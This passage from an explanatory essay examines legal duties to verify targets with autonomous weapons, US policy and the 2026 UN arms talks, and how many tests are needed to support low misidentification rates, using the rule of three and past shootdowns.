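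The ICRC gives reasons to expect machines to do worse in war than in tests. An enemy may deceive their sensors or attack their software, and the machines may interact unexpectedly with other weapons. Copies of the same software can also repeat one mistake across a whole force, whereas soldiers are more likely to make different mistakes. Heller's prediction may still come true for some tasks. A machine could become better at recognising supersonic missiles over open sea long before it became better at recognising fighters in a town, so a claim of better compliance needs evidence for each task and setting.

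Some objections do not depend on accuracy. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heller replies that the machine does not really decide, because people have chosen the kinds of target it will attack. That reply is convincing for a weapon that intercepts missiles, which carry nobody, but less convincing for one that attacks people, because choosing a category of target does not involve considering the particular person who will die.

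### Does an available check become a legal duty?

No treaty requires a force to compare a target's label with its movement. The drafters of Article 57 deliberately left open which steps attackers must take. But if a check is available, quick and reasonably reliable, it is hard to argue that attackers who ignored it did everything feasible.

Military manuals and official statements also support checking the information used to identify targets. The Danish manual, as Sari describes it, asks for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said that commanders must rely on information from all sources reasonably available to them. The first precaution in the US manual's list is to review how accurate and reliable the information is. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must direct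 their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Reading a height already on a display takes a few seconds, so it will nearly always be feasible. Moving a second aircraft closer to look at a target may not be feasible if it would expose that aircraft to attack or take too long. For a building on a target list, comparing the file with recent satellite images is usually feasible, because the building stays in place and there is time to check.

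It is less clear whether a state must acquire a check it does not yet have. Kimberley Trapp, another scholar Sari cites, argues that states have a duty to develop the means of gathering information, in proportion to their resources. On that view, a wealthy force could not excuse a misidentification by saying it had never connected its radar to civil flight data. The text of Article 57 does not state such a duty, but a state's lawyers could raise the question during an Article 36 review, while the design can still be changed.

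A duty to run a check is also not a duty to act on its result. An alarm may be false, so it should prompt a further look, but there may be no time for one if a missile is seconds away.

### US policy and the UN talks

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition, which Sari still treats as current, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, and more testing after a system is changed. An autonomous weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended must stop or ask them for further input. This requirement is close to a hold, but the directive does not prescribe any particular check of a target's identity.

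The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that target objects such as missiles to defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks. Patriot and Aegis do this kind of work, so the exemption covers the setting in which the best-documented mistakes occurred. Exempt systems still need testing and legal review.

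Pressure to move faster is growing. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). What the policy covers is also in dispute. Tan (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of rewriting them.

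International talks have not produced binding rules. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They asked a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the convention works by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

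*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

The experts' draft from June 2026 would require an appropriate level of human judgement and control, and weapons whose critical functions are adequately predictable and reliable. Sari criticises it for not specifying which parts of verification a machine may perform. The draft also doesn't define adequate reliability, which a force can determine only by choosing an acceptable error rate and testing for it.

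### How many tests are enough?

Suppose testers present a system with 3,000 harmless aircraft and it labels none of them hostile. Its true error rate might still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have appeared. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The testers want to find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a clean record. They set this probability to 5 percent and take the natural logarithm of both sides:

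n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, it gives an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, on the error rate. If the true rate were higher than that, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of making no errors. So the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but they can't say it is zero.

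That may not be good enough, because at that rate the 41,000 coalition flights in the Iraq example would have produced 41 false hostiles. To support a rate of no more than one in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 error-free trials.

Supporting an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if no errors occur, 4,700 if one occurs, and 6,300 if two occur. Testers also need to fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If its makers could repeat the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of having an error-free test to report would rise to 40 percent.

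The rule also assumes independent trials. A hundred readings from each of 30 flights make 3,000 readings, but if the system tends to get a whole flight right or wrong, they are worth little more than 30 independent trials. A test with no errors would then support only the claim that the error rate is below about 10 percent.

A long clean record on harmless aircraft doesn't show whether a system can identify real threats, because a system that never labels anything hostile would have a perfect record too. Testers therefore have to measure missed enemies separately, along with how often the system holds and how long each hold lasts.

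### Testing what goes wrong in war

The ICRC notes that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. In war, these include broken equipment. The shootdowns described earlier suggest five conditions a test should include.

| Condition | Why it belongs in the test | What testers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| IFF has failed | The Tornado apparently did not reply, and the Gettysburg's own system was faulty | The system does not treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy |
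| A data link or radio is down | The Patriot crew lacked a wider picture, and the operator in Tehran could not reach his command centre | The system shows what information is missing and follows a safe rule when nobody answers |
| A radar is misaligned | Iran blamed this for the loss of Flight 752 | The system notices that known aircraft or landmarks appear in the wrong place |
| Civil aircraft are nearby | A stray military reply became attached to Flight 655 | Information about one aircraft stays with that aircraft |
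| An object is of an unfamiliar type | Software may force it into the nearest class on its list | The system answers "unknown" and holds |

Testers have to report results for each condition as well as for the whole test. Suppose only 100 of the 3,000 trials involve failed IFF. If the system makes no errors, testers can conclude from those 100 trials only that the error rate is below about 3 percent when IFF fails. The overall figure of 1 in 1,000 would be misleading in a war where IFF failed more often than it did in the test.

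Faults can also occur together, as they apparently did in the Tornado case. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so testing each combination 3,000 times would take 96,000 trials. No force could fly that many with real aircraft, so it would have to choose the most dangerous combinations and simulate most of the rest.

*Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), could help with that choice. It describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions for each. Testers could add a fault to each scenario and decide beforehand what the system should do.

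### Simulations, old recordings and live traffic

A simulation can run thousands of trials overnight and include missiles that nobody could safely fire at a ship. But it contains only what its designers thought to include. Bhutia and colleagues' simulated airliners, for example, all flew more slowly than Flight 655, the airliner the Vincennes shot down. A simulation with their speed limits could run a million trials without producing an airliner that fast. The rule of three would then give a very low error rate, but only for the simulated traffic.

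Recordings of real events avoid that problem, but there are few of them. Replaying the Vincennes tapes is a good test of whether a check would have detected that the aircraft was climbing, but it is only one trial, and designers who already know the answer may have built the check around it. Old recordings also come from old equipment and may lack information that a new system needs. They cannot show how a crew would have responded to a warning.

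Live civil traffic offers far more data. A force could run a check beside an existing radar, with no connection to a weapon, and count how often it labels a known airliner hostile. A radar that tracks 500 airliners a day would reach 3,000 in six days. But these flights would not be fully independent, because they would share one radar and a few airways. A week with a well-aligned radar would also not show how the check performs when the radar is misaligned. And because the traffic would include no missiles, the trial could not measure how often the check would clear a real attacker.

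Each method can expose weaknesses in the others. Testers can compare simulated airliners with recorded ones, use the differences to correct the simulation, and then fly fewer real trials, under the conditions where the simulation predicts trouble. The last trials should use scenarios that the designers have not seen. If the designers then change the software to fix an error, the new version needs new scenarios, because the old ones are no longer a fair test.

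### A known fault can still kill

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. Before the 2003 shootdowns, exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode 4, and operational tests had exposed Patriot's misclassifications. The armed forces already had the warnings they needed, so more trials would not have helped.

A warning also has to reach the crew. The Gettysburg's watch team could not allow for an IFF fault they did not know about.

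Repairs to military equipment can take years, so a force needs a temporary measure for every serious fault it finds. If tests show that IFF often misses friendly aircraft, the force can, on the day it gets the results, stop counting a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. It can also mark the fault on the crew's display, require a second source before firing, or switch off automatic fire when friendly aircraft are returning. One named official should have the authority to keep the weapon out of service until the repair has passed a new test, since otherwise each office can assume that another is dealing with the fault.

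A known fault also changes what the law requires of attackers. If a radar has a record of showing airliners in the wrong position, attackers who rely on it alone cannot easily claim that they did everything feasible to verify the target.
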